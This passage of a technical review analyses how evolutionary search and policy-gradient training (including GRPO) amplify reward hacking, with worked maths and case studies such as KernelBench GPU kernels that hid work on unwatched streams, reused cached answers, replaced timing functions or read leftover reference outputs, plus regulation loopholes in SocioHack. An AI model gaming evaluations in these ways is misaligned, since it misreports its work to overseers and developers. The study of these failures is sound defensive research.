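An unreliable exploit can still get lost at the start, because every network plays one episode and only the top ten play 30 more. If the exploit works in a quarter of episodes, the network has a one-in-four chance of reaching the top ten. After that it is fairly safe, because the chance that the exploit fails in all 30 extra episodes is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600, and a single million-point success brings the average above 33,000.

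The other children inherit the exploit with noise added. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, used a similar GA to train a simulated humanoid. (Joel Lehman also led the 2018 collection of anecdotes.) Its population was 12,501 and the top 5 percent became parents, so each parent had about 20 children. If a fraction s of an exploiter's children can still use the exploit, and exploiters always outscore the rest, their number m changes each generation as

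$$m_{\text{next}} = 1 + 20\,s\,m$$

where the 1 is the unaltered copy. With s at one half, a single exploiter becomes 11, then 111, then 1,111, which is more than enough to fill all 625 parent places. With s at 1 percent, the number stays close to one, and the exploit survives almost entirely through the unaltered copy.

LLM-driven evolution, in which a language model writes the mutations to a program, can spread exploits in the same way. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on such systems, warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. In the paper's system, a second agent inspects each program, and those it flags cannot become parents.

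*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports on evolved programs that chose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two of four early runs reported a score of 95.6, the same as the model's score with no memory limit. The programs had left out the step that cuts the selection down to the allowed size, and the evaluator never checked the size. The researchers added the check, repaired both programs and tested them again. In a later run, they had to discard a program that had changed code meant to be off limits.

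An exploit can survive in even more places in a quality-diversity archive, because each cell keeps its own best candidate. Dharna and colleagues describe a MAP-Elites search for prompts that get unsafe answers out of a language model. Some prompts instead caused the scoring model to label safe answers unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work. The researchers fixed this by having a judge compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

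### Eight percent of a step in canonical ES

Canonical ES keeps no network unchanged. It moves its central network by a weighted average of the noise in the top 50 of 798 copies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues make the weight of the copy in place j proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(j), so the winner's share is

$$w_1 = \frac{\ln 50.5}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\ln 50.5 - \ln j\right)} \approx \frac{3.92}{47.6} \approx 0.082$$

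The winner gets this share whether it scored 20,000 or a million. One lucky episode therefore moves the central network about 8 percent of the way toward the copy that played it. The other 49 copies add their own noise to the move. The next generation starts from the updated network with fresh noise and has to find the exploit again.

An exploit's influence on the update grows quickly when several copies find it at the same time. The top ten of the 798 copies supply 51 percent of the weight, so an exploit that reaches only ten copies accounts for about half of the update.

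OpenAI's ES is much less sensitive to the top few copies. In the version Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe, each copy's weight is its rank, scaled to run from 0 to almost 1. With 798 copies, the top-ranked copy supplies only 0.25 percent of the total weight. The optimizer then rescales the whole step, so these shares describe each copy's contribution to the step, not the step's length.

### Average scores over noisy copies

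If an ES uses raw scores, its update climbs the average score of the noisy copies:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

Suppose every copy in one region of weights scores 10 by playing honestly. In another region, a fraction q of the copies score 100 with an exploit and the rest score 0. The average there is 100q, which is above 10 only if q is above 0.1. An exploit that scores ten times as much as honest play can therefore have a lower average if it breaks under small changes to the weights.

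Ranking the scores changes this threshold. In a generation where half of the 798 copies lean toward the exploit and half play honestly, an exploit copy outranks an honest one with probability q, so the exploit half has the higher average rank only if q is above one half. In canonical ES, the exploit half supplies most of the weight once ten of its 399 copies (2.5 percent) succeed.

| How ES uses the scores | Success rate needed, prize of 100 | Success rate needed, prize of 1,000,000 |
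|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10% | 0.001% |
| Ranks of all copies (OpenAI's ES) | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted top 50 of 798 (canonical ES) | About 2.5% | About 2.5% |

The Q\*bert network triggered its bug in 8 of 30 episodes (27 percent), which is enough for canonical ES in this example but not for OpenAI's ES. That fits with only canonical ES finding the bug, but with three runs of each, it could easily be a coincidence. Noisy copies of the network may also have triggered the bug less often than the network itself.

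Recent work on language models often instead uses z-scores, which subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) lists both options, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses z-scores. Rescaling every score in the same way doesn't change which half has the higher average, so the thresholds are the same as for raw scores. But it limits how much one outlier can increase the step size. Among 30 copies, a lone success gets a z-score of √29, about 5.4, however large the prize.

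### What Lehman and colleagues tested

Lehman and colleagues used artificial landscapes with two parameters to show how averaging over noisy copies changes a search. They compared this with finite differences, which estimate the slope at one point by changing each parameter very slightly.

One landscape had a ridge that rose steadily while getting narrower. With wide noise (σ = 0.12), ES stopped partway along because too many copies fell off the sides. It got further with less noise, and finite differences followed the ridge to the end. An exploit that needs precise weights is like the far end of that ridge. In another landscape, several small peaks lay on the way to a much larger one. ES with wide noise passed over the small peaks because they contributed little to the average, while finite differences got stuck on the first.

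Wide noise can also help a search reach an exploit. In a landscape with a flat gap where every score was zero, ES with σ = 0.18 reached the higher scores on the other side because some of its noisy copies landed there, while finite differences stopped at the edge. When there was nothing beyond the gap, ES did not cross it. Lehman and colleagues point out that a GA's population could also cross such a gap.

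On a doughnut-shaped landscape, with high scores on a ring and zero in the middle, ES with σ = 0.16 settled in the hole. The central network had the worst possible score, but the noisy copies around it scored well on average. In principle, the copies could exploit a bug throughout training while the network that researchers keep at the end does not.

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the same tendency toward robust weights appears in a real task. They trained a humanoid to walk with ES, a GA and the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO, using the same network of about 167,000 weights, until each method reached a score of around 6,000. They took ten networks from each method and measured each one's average score over 1,000 episodes. They then made 1,000 noisy versions of every network and ran each for 100 episodes. They defined a network's robustness as the median score of its noisy versions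 divided by its own average score.

Under weight noise of σ = 0.02, the ES networks were significantly more robust than the others. The GA networks did worse than the ES networks even when tested with only the much smaller noise from their own training (σ = 0.00224). The TRPO networks were also more robust than the GA networks, although TRPO never adds noise to the weights.

This result supports the idea that ES avoids solutions that depend on exact weights, and it bears on the claim, examined in a later section, that ES resists reward hacking in language models. It is weaker evidence about bugs, because ES had trained with the same noise the test used, and no one checked whether any of the gaits exploited the simulator. A gait that exploits a bug almost any flailing body can trigger would easily pass the robustness test.

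Robustness to changes in the weights also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the game, as the uneven scores of the Q\*bert network showed.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES step and a finite-difference step become the same as the number of copies grows. But the finite differences in that proof use the same random noise as ES, which need not be small. With wide noise, both methods increase the average reward over a neighbourhood of parameters. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the effect that Lehman and colleagues found, though shrinking the noise width σ does remove it.

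### The slow start of policy gradients

How quickly policy-gradient training adopts an exploit depends mainly on how often the agent already uses it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for a softmax policy, under which an action's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. If the agent makes a single choice between an exploit, which it picks with probability p, and honest play, and the exploit gives D more reward, then the exploit's score rises at a rate of p(1 − p)D.

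The average reward is pD above the honest reward. The exploit therefore beats it by D(1 − p), and its score rises at the rate Dp(1 − p). The honest action's score falls at the same rate, so the gap z between the two scores grows as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2D\,p(1-p)$$

In a softmax, p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in the gap. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

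The square on p makes the start very slow. One factor of p is there because the agent rarely tries the exploit, and the other because a softmax probability near zero hardly responds to a small change in score. Solving the equation for the time that p takes to grow from p₀ to one half gives

$$T = \frac{1}{2D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

For a rare exploit this is roughly 1/(2Dp₀), so an exploit ten times as rare takes about ten times as long, and a prize ten times as large cuts the time to a tenth. This sensitivity to the size of the prize sharply distinguishes policy gradients on raw rewards from an ES that uses ranks. With raw rewards, a million-point bug could take over the policy quickly after being found a few times, unless reward clipping has shrunk the prize.

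The size of the gap also depends on what else the agent learns. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both policies give the worst action a probability of 0.94. The one that gives the best action 0.05 and the second-best 0.01 learns quickly, but the one with those two probabilities swapped behaves very differently. If the best action is an exploit and the second-best is honest play, the swapped start lets honest play take over first. The exploit's reward is then only 0.1 higher than that of the agent's usual play. Starting from 0.01, the exploit's probability would take about 540 units of time to reach one half, compared with 54 if the difference in reward were 1.

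Mei and colleagues also prove that exact softmax policy gradients eventually reach the best action. Exact gradients include actions the agent has not yet tried, unlike the gradients used in real training. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that even exact gradients can take exponentially long in games with many steps.

A slow start followed by a rapid rise also makes it risky to declare a run free of exploits. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* that reinforcement learning can stall on a series of plateaus because the agent's current behaviour determines what data it learns from next. An agent with a flat score may be on such a plateau, with a bug still within reach.

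### How GRPO speeds up rare successes

To get an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update reinforces it, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of answers succeed, a success gets

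$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

With one success among eight answers, p is 1/8 and the success's advantage, A, is √7, or about 2.65. Each failure gets −0.38. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also gives the formula for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under that formula, the same success gets 0.875, about a third as much.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the growth equation for the two-way choice. The standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), so D cancels and the speed becomes

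$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}$$

The time to adopt a rare exploit now grows as 1/√p rather than 1/p. The table gives the time to reach a probability of one half, with D = 1 for the plain policy gradient. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 9.8 |
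| 0.001 | 506 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 100 |

The last column assumes groups large enough to include the exploit regularly. With groups of eight and an exploit that appears once in a thousand answers, more than 99 percent of groups contain no exploit. If all non-exploit answers fail, those groups provide no learning signal, and the time again grows as 1/p. GRPO is then about 2.65 times as fast as the plain policy gradient with D = 1.

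Clipping also slows the growth of an exploit's probability, because an answer stops contributing to the update once training on a batch has raised its probability by a set fraction, often 20 percent. If the limit applies to whole answers, as in Mroueh's formula, the exploit's probability takes roughly 34 rounds to grow from 0.001 to one half, and the policy has to sample the exploit in every round.

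GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens very large ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images with a deliberately extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. This is a reward loophole, since the scoring worked as written. A larger model judged 48 to 53 percent of the answers to be reward hacking with GRPO, and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

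The researchers credit GRPO's normalization, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. One refusal among eight answers gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. When rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the larger advantage, because a lone success gets only 1 under RLOO. But normalization can't be the whole explanation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the spread, reached 67.2 percent with the smallest model and 45.5 percent with one four times as large.

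### Wrong answers that GRPO made more common

The calculations so far assume that the exploit earns more than honest play. But in many language-model tasks, a checking program gives the same reward to a correct answer and to a wrong one that it accepts. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, a model trained with GRPO gives more accepted answers than the starting model did, but the proof doesn't establish whether the extra ones are correct.

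In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested this with a planted flaw. Their model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error elsewhere, so copying the hint was enough to pass. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt.

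On test problems, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Wrong answers rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent of accepted answers. All five runs changed in the same direction, and a second fine-tuning mixture gave a similar result. Each GRPO run used only 320 sampled answers.

The checker gave the wrong answers it accepted the same reward as correct ones, so something else must have favoured the wrong ones. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so a large share tends to grow. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can make copied hints even more likely, because all of them depend on the same weights.

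In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the starting share of wrong answers among accepted ones. At 10 percent, correctness improved throughout the recorded training. At 30 percent it improved and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. The language model started above 50 percent because the researchers had taught it to copy hints. The language model experiment is therefore strong evidence that GRPO can amplify an existing exploit, but it doesn't show whether GRPO would have found one.

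In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with standard GRPO on coding tasks found an exploit in the grading program during training and then used it in 49.8 percent of cases. Adding a penalty for outputs that the initial model would rarely have produced, such as a newly discovered exploit, cut this rate to almost zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

### Flaws that work on one prompt or on all of them

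Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, asked why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking and others find that the trained model merely inherits it. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

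With GRPO in groups of eight, when a wrong answer worked on only one problem, its average share of the accepted answers fell by about 10 percentage points, from about 13 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, its share rose by 66 points. The share went from falling to rising when about 27 percent of the problems accepted the answer.

The number of problems that accept the wrong answer matters because all the problems share one set of weights. Training makes the answer more likely where the checker accepts it and less likely where the checker rejects it, and the decrease carries over to problems where the answer would have worked. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of accepting problems no longer mattered.

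The result depends partly on the learning rate. With exact gradients and the Adam optimizer, the two largest learning rates amplified even the wrong answer that worked on only one problem. Li and colleagues also used earlier training to plant the wrong answers in a network with about 100,000 weights, so the 27 percent threshold is unlikely to carry over to large models.

If the general pattern carries over, a bug like the one GenProg exposed, where deleting the answer files made every candidate pass, should spread more easily under GRPO than a fault in the tests for a single task. The order in which developers fix bugs would also matter. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that stopped the same number of wrong answers from being accepted. Removing the exploit that worked everywhere left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate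 at a higher learning rate.

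## GPU kernel benchmarks: similar flaws met by evolution and by reinforcement learning

Language models now write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), and both evolutionary search and policy-gradient training have exploited flaws in the software that scores those programs. Several cases come from the same benchmark, so they are easier to compare than a Q\*bert run and a NetHack run. The systems still differ in their language models, safeguards and amount of search.

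A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Neural networks spend most of their computing time in kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, comes with ready-made kernels, but a specialist can often write a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, has 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, and the language model has to write a kernel that produces the same output faster. The evaluation program runs both on random inputs, compares the outputs and times them. The usual score is

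$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{time taken by the reference}}{\text{time taken by the new kernel}}$$

if the outputs agree to within a small tolerance, and zero otherwise. A kernel can therefore earn a false score by passing the comparison without doing the work, or by doing the work while the clock isn't running.

### Sakana's evolved kernels

In February 2025 Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to evolve GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Language models first translate the PyTorch reference into a working kernel. In each later round, the system shows them up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for four new ones. Some prompts ask for a cross between earlier kernels. The system tests the proposals and records the results for use in the next round. The language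 models' weights never change, so the search improves only through the kernels it keeps.

Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186. A few operations ran more than 50 times as fast. Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times.

Some of those kernels were bogus. Import AI (2025) recounts that a Twitter user examined them and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. Sakana then said in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

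This environment bug was exploited during evolutionary search, but evolution may not have been needed to find it. The same kind of correctness test was also used to check whether a first translation had worked, so a faulty kernel could in principle have passed before selection for speed began.

Sakana AI has since replaced the February claims on its website with the abstract of a revised paper. Others have had to check the old results before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels on 59 problems with those in Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each problem, its reviewers start with the fastest archived kernel marked correct, reject it if it games the test or merely calls PyTorch, and move on to the next fastest.

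### Tasks with an easy way out

The revised paper covers a different set of flaws. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the evolutionary system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated.

They excluded tasks whose outputs always lay between −0.01 and 0.01, and tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the input, because a kernel can pass the correctness check on such tasks with a rough or constant answer. They also excluded tasks whose reference program the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged wasteful. Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks had at least one of these flaws, and most of those had a wasteful reference program.

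In one excluded task, the last main step is a softmax over a single number, which always gives

$$\frac{e^x}{e^x} = 1$$

whatever x is. The evolved kernel wrote in the 1 and ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference. One score of that size adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks.

Another excluded task multiplies an N-by-N diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary N-by-M matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies all the zeros, which takes on the order of N²M operations. The evolved kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes NM operations, and was 51 times as fast.

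A model trained by reinforcement learning found the same shortcut. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting 64-fold speedup on this task as a success, while Lange and colleagues list their own version among "cheating" kernels. The CUDA-L1 team has the better case, because the kernel gives the right answer for any input values and any competent programmer would make the same change. The fault lies in using such a slow program as the baseline.

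The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore doesn't measure how much of the evolved speed came from environment bugs. It includes both answers that work only because the task is badly designed and real improvements on poor code.

### CUDA-L1 and the unwatched queue

The language model trained in CUDA-L1 also exploited an undisputed bug. CUDA-L1 fine-tuned the model on working CUDA code, then on the model's own successful kernels, and finally trained it with GRPO, using the measured speedup as the reward.

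A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and several streams can run at once. KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the main stream. Some of the trained model's kernels ran their computations on extra streams, so the clock stopped while the GPU was still working. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 percent) did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x. After Li and colleagues made the clock wait for every stream and added other safeguards, the final system's speedup averaged 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x.

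They list other exploits from the early training. Some kernels reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data. Others saved an answer under the memory address of its input and returned it whenever a new input had the same address. The saved answer should have been wrong for the new input but was occasionally close enough to pass. GitHub users pointed out another trick, in which the kernel returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check read the values, after timing had ended.

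These cases show that training with GRPO can exploit a bug in the evaluation program on a large share of tasks. But CUDA-L1 is not a pure case of policy-gradient training, because it borrows a central part of LLM-driven evolution. Every prompt contains two earlier kernels with their scores, which the model has to compare before it writes a new one. The system sorts its successful kernels into groups by score and picks group i with probability

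$$P_i = \frac{\exp\left((\bar{s}_i-\mu)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\bar{s}_j-\mu)/\tau\right)}$$

where s̄ is a group's average score, μ is the average over all groups, and τ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Li and colleagues subtract μ to keep very large scores from dominating, but the subtraction cancels out of the fraction and changes nothing. If τ were 5, the first pick would fall on a group with a speedup of 18 about 27 times as often as on one with a speedup of 1.5.

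A kernel with a false score could influence later ones in two ways. GRPO makes the model more likely to produce its code, and the prompts include it as an example to follow. The second works even if the weights never change, and it is also how a falsely scored parent influences its descendants in an evolutionary system. The count of 82 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that could have separated the effects of evolution and reinforcement learning. They tried evolution with four language models with fixed weights, and GRPO without the examples in the prompt. The table gives average speedups over the 250 tasks, with failures counted as zero.

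| Method | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Evolution, Llama 3.1 405B | 1.18 |
| Evolution, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.32 |
| Evolution, OpenAI o1 | 1.35 |
| Evolution, DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| GRPO without examples | 2.41 |
| GRPO with random examples | 2.14 |
| GRPO with examples chosen by score | 3.12 |

They don't report how many exploits each method found. Those counts would be more useful here than the speedups, which also include gains from inefficient reference programs.

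### Kevin and the leftover answers

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe a memory flaw that looks much like Sakana's. They trained the language model QwQ-32B with GRPO on 180 KernelBench tasks. During training, the model had four turns to write a kernel and revise it after receiving the test results.

KernelBench ran the reference program immediately before the new kernel, so the new kernel's output could occupy memory that still held the reference's correct answers. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the correct values already filled the rest. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

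An optimizer would not need a rare stroke of luck to exploit this bug. Suppose a complete kernel is exactly as fast as the reference, and its running time is proportional to the share f of the output that it computes. Its measured speedup is then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{f}$$

so a kernel that computes half the output scores 2 and one that computes a tenth scores 10. Every omission raises the score. Feldt's landing programs had to get past heavy penalties to reach their overflow, but here both evolution and policy gradients could approach the exploit in small steps. An ordinary programming mistake that leaves out the last few rows would be enough to start.

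The Kevin paper does not show that the trained model used this flaw. Baronio and colleagues describe the repair among their changes to the benchmark. They report that their models obtained undeserved reward by copying the PyTorch reference, inheriting its code, and wrapping a broken kernel with a fallback to PyTorch. These are all reward loopholes, because the evaluation correctly judged the output to be right but did not enforce the intended task of writing a CUDA kernel.

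The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits of the benchmark, including kernels that do no work and pass because the evaluation reads the output from the reference's memory. This is the extreme case of the flaw Baronio and colleagues repaired, and it also fits Sakana's description of a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check. Both teams used early versions of KernelBench, and the lab thanks Sakana and Cognition AI, the company behind Kevin, for helping to expose the benchmark's limitations.

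The two flaws are therefore probably the same, or closely related, although Sakana's short statement doesn't give enough detail to be sure. The outcomes can't be compared, because Sakana's search ran with the flaw unfixed, while the Kevin team fixed it. The two cases show that evolution exploited the bug, but they provide very little evidence about whether GRPO would have done so.

The other exploits in the Kevin study depended heavily on which model the training started from. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, often copied the reference. Baronio and colleagues scored each kernel as

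$$S = 0.3 + \text{speedup}$$

if its output was correct, and zero otherwise. A copy of the reference runs at the reference's speed and scores 1.3. An honest kernel that runs at half that speed scores only 0.8, and the smaller model struggled to write even that. If a copy is the only one of 16 answers with any reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

Baronio and colleagues blame this normalization for reinforcing the copies so strongly, and they moved to the larger QwQ-32B partly because it could solve tasks legitimately. The larger model still exploited the reward in a milder way. On Level 2 tasks, it rewrote the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch, until the team gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functions.

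Sakana's revised paper compares its evolutionary system with Kevin on the same 200 tasks. The evolutionary system's reported speedups were much larger, and Lange and colleagues attribute most of them to flaws in the benchmark. This does not prove that evolution is better at finding flaws, because the evolutionary system used several commercial models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Kevin was a single 32-billion-parameter model trained under stricter rules.

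### Agents without training on the task

Language models also produce these exploits without training on kernel tasks. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia built a benchmark of 235 problems and ran language-model agents on it to produce strong baseline kernels. They describe no training of the agents. Automatic checks and a language-model judge together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, as exploits.

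| Exploit | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|
| Computing with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Hiding work on an unwatched stream | 100 |
| Saving an answer and returning it during timing | 67 |
| Others | 29 |

The most common category, lower precision, is a doubtful case. It breaks the rules of a task that asks for 32-bit numbers, but Lin and colleagues allow it where the result is accurate enough, and engineers often use it deliberately. Without this category, the rate is about 8 percent.

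The experiment had an evolutionary element. Several agents worked on each problem independently, and after every round the system showed the valid solutions to the next group, which could build on them. The system removed rejected submissions first, so an exploit that the checks caught could not become a parent, and selection between rounds can hardly explain why agents kept submitting such exploits. Within a round, an agent could still test a kernel, see the result and try again, so some exploits may have come from repeated attempts to raise a score.

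Even a low rate of such proposals can produce many exploits among the final results. Suppose that 2.5 percent of kernels hide work on another stream, about the share that Lin and colleagues caught, and that a kernel of this kind always looks fastest. If a system generates n independent kernels for a task and keeps the fastest, the chance that it keeps an exploit is

$$1 - 0.975^{\,n}$$

With n = 16, this is 33 percent, almost exactly the share of CUDA-L1's kernels that used the same trick. The agreement is a coincidence, since the models, benchmarks and checks all differed. But a rate of one in three does not require a training method that is good at finding bugs, because choosing the best of 16 attempts from an unchanged model could produce it.

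Policy-gradient training may still have played a part earlier. Developers commonly train the models behind such agents with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and a model could learn to game tests that way. Accounts of KernelBench exploits had also been public since early 2025, so some models' training data may have included them. "Untrained" here means only that nobody trained the agents on these problems.

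### How much the proposing model explains

Random noise produced the new behaviour in the Atari experiments, whereas in kernel writing both methods get it from a language model with extensive programming knowledge. Extra streams and saved results are standard ways to make software faster, so a model can use one simply to speed up a kernel and accidentally exploit a gap in the evaluation. The same can happen when a model leaves something out, such as the step for keeping memory within its limit that the evolved KV-cache programs skipped.

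This would explain why the same tricks turn up in systems that learn in different ways.

| Flaw | Where it turned up |
|---|---|
| Clock ignores work on other streams | CUDA-L1 (GRPO with scored examples); Nvidia's agents (no training described) |
| Evaluation accepts saved answers | CUDA-L1; Nvidia's agents |
| Output can wait until the clock has stopped | CUDA-L1; Nvidia's agents |
| Reference's answers remain in memory | Probably the AI CUDA Engineer (evolution); repaired by the Kevin team |
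| Reference is needlessly slow | AI CUDA Engineer; CUDA-L1 |

On this view, the language model largely determines which exploits appear, and the optimizer determines how common they become. The amount of copying changed when the Kevin team kept GRPO but replaced the starting model, which supports this view. The support is limited because they also tightened the checks.

Evidence also suggests that the search method matters, at least for measured speed. In the CUDA-L1 experiments, GRPO did worse with randomly chosen examples than with none, and better with examples chosen by score. Baronio and colleagues compared independent attempts with repeated revision, using 128 kernels per task for each method. The original QwQ-32B reached 0.42 times PyTorch's speed with 128 independent attempts and 0.53 times with 16 series of eight revisions. For Kevin, the trained model, the figures were 0.65 and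 1.10. The gap between the two methods was fairly small for the original model and much larger for Kevin.

That comparison tests feedback more than evolution, because each series built only on its own earlier kernels and no step selected the best ones across series. It also holds the number of kernels equal, even though a revision takes more compute to generate because its prompt includes the earlier attempts. A method that uses feedback to produce faster kernels could plausibly use it to produce better exploits too, but neither study counted exploits by search method.

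Counting these tricks would require a test that doesn't depend on recognizing each one. The Stanford lab suggests comparing every result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, so the job takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, something is wrong, whichever method produced it. However, the test misses smaller false speedups. A kernel that needs 0.7 milliseconds to do the full computation could skip three quarters of the work and still stay above the limit.

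## Counting the flaws each method finds: simulated regulations and game testing

The kernel studies rarely counted exploits by search method, but researchers have made such counts in two other settings. One team compared a policy-gradient method, an evolutionary method and plain sampling by how many known loopholes each found in simulated regulations. Software engineers have also built agents to find bugs in games and compared how many each kind of agent finds.

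### Regulations with known loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) presents SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Each gives a language model a role, a set of rules and a way to earn points. Their flaws are reward loopholes rather than environment bugs, because the rules work as written but fail to achieve their purpose.

The systems fall into three subsets. The 32 historical systems reproduce real regulations, on subjects such as bankruptcy and airline tickets, but omit the amendments that later closed documented loopholes. Those amendments serve as the answer key. For the 20 synthetic systems, a language model wrote new rules around a planted loophole and people checked the result. The 20 fictional systems are versions of the synthetic ones set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, with the same points and mechanics.

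The model in training, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan in ordinary language, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, matches the plan to actions on a fixed list, works out their effects from a description that the first model is not given, and adds up the points.

After each round, the program turns every successful exploit into a new rule that prohibits it and adds that rule to the next prompt. A plan that breaks any of these rules, or that makes no sense, earns nothing. Every other plan earns

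$$R = \eta + q$$

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is the plan's rank within its group, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Even the worst plan that obeys the new rules therefore earns more than a repeat of an old exploit.

The training algorithm is the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO. It gets ten rounds of six plans, or 60 plans per rule system, and the alternatives get the same number:

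- Plain sampling draws all 60 plans from the original model, with no feedback.
- Iterative prompting also leaves the model unchanged, but shows it the growing list of prohibited exploits.
- EvoPrompt, a form of LLM-driven evolution, starts from a population of sampled plans. It picks two parents, with better plans more likely to be chosen, and has a language model combine them and then alter the result. The highest-scoring plans stay in the population.

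### Recall, precision and feasibility

The main measure is recall, the share of the answer key that a method's plans matched. Gemini-3-flash judges whether a plan exploits the weakness that a given amendment closes.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (Dr. GRPO) | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
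| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |

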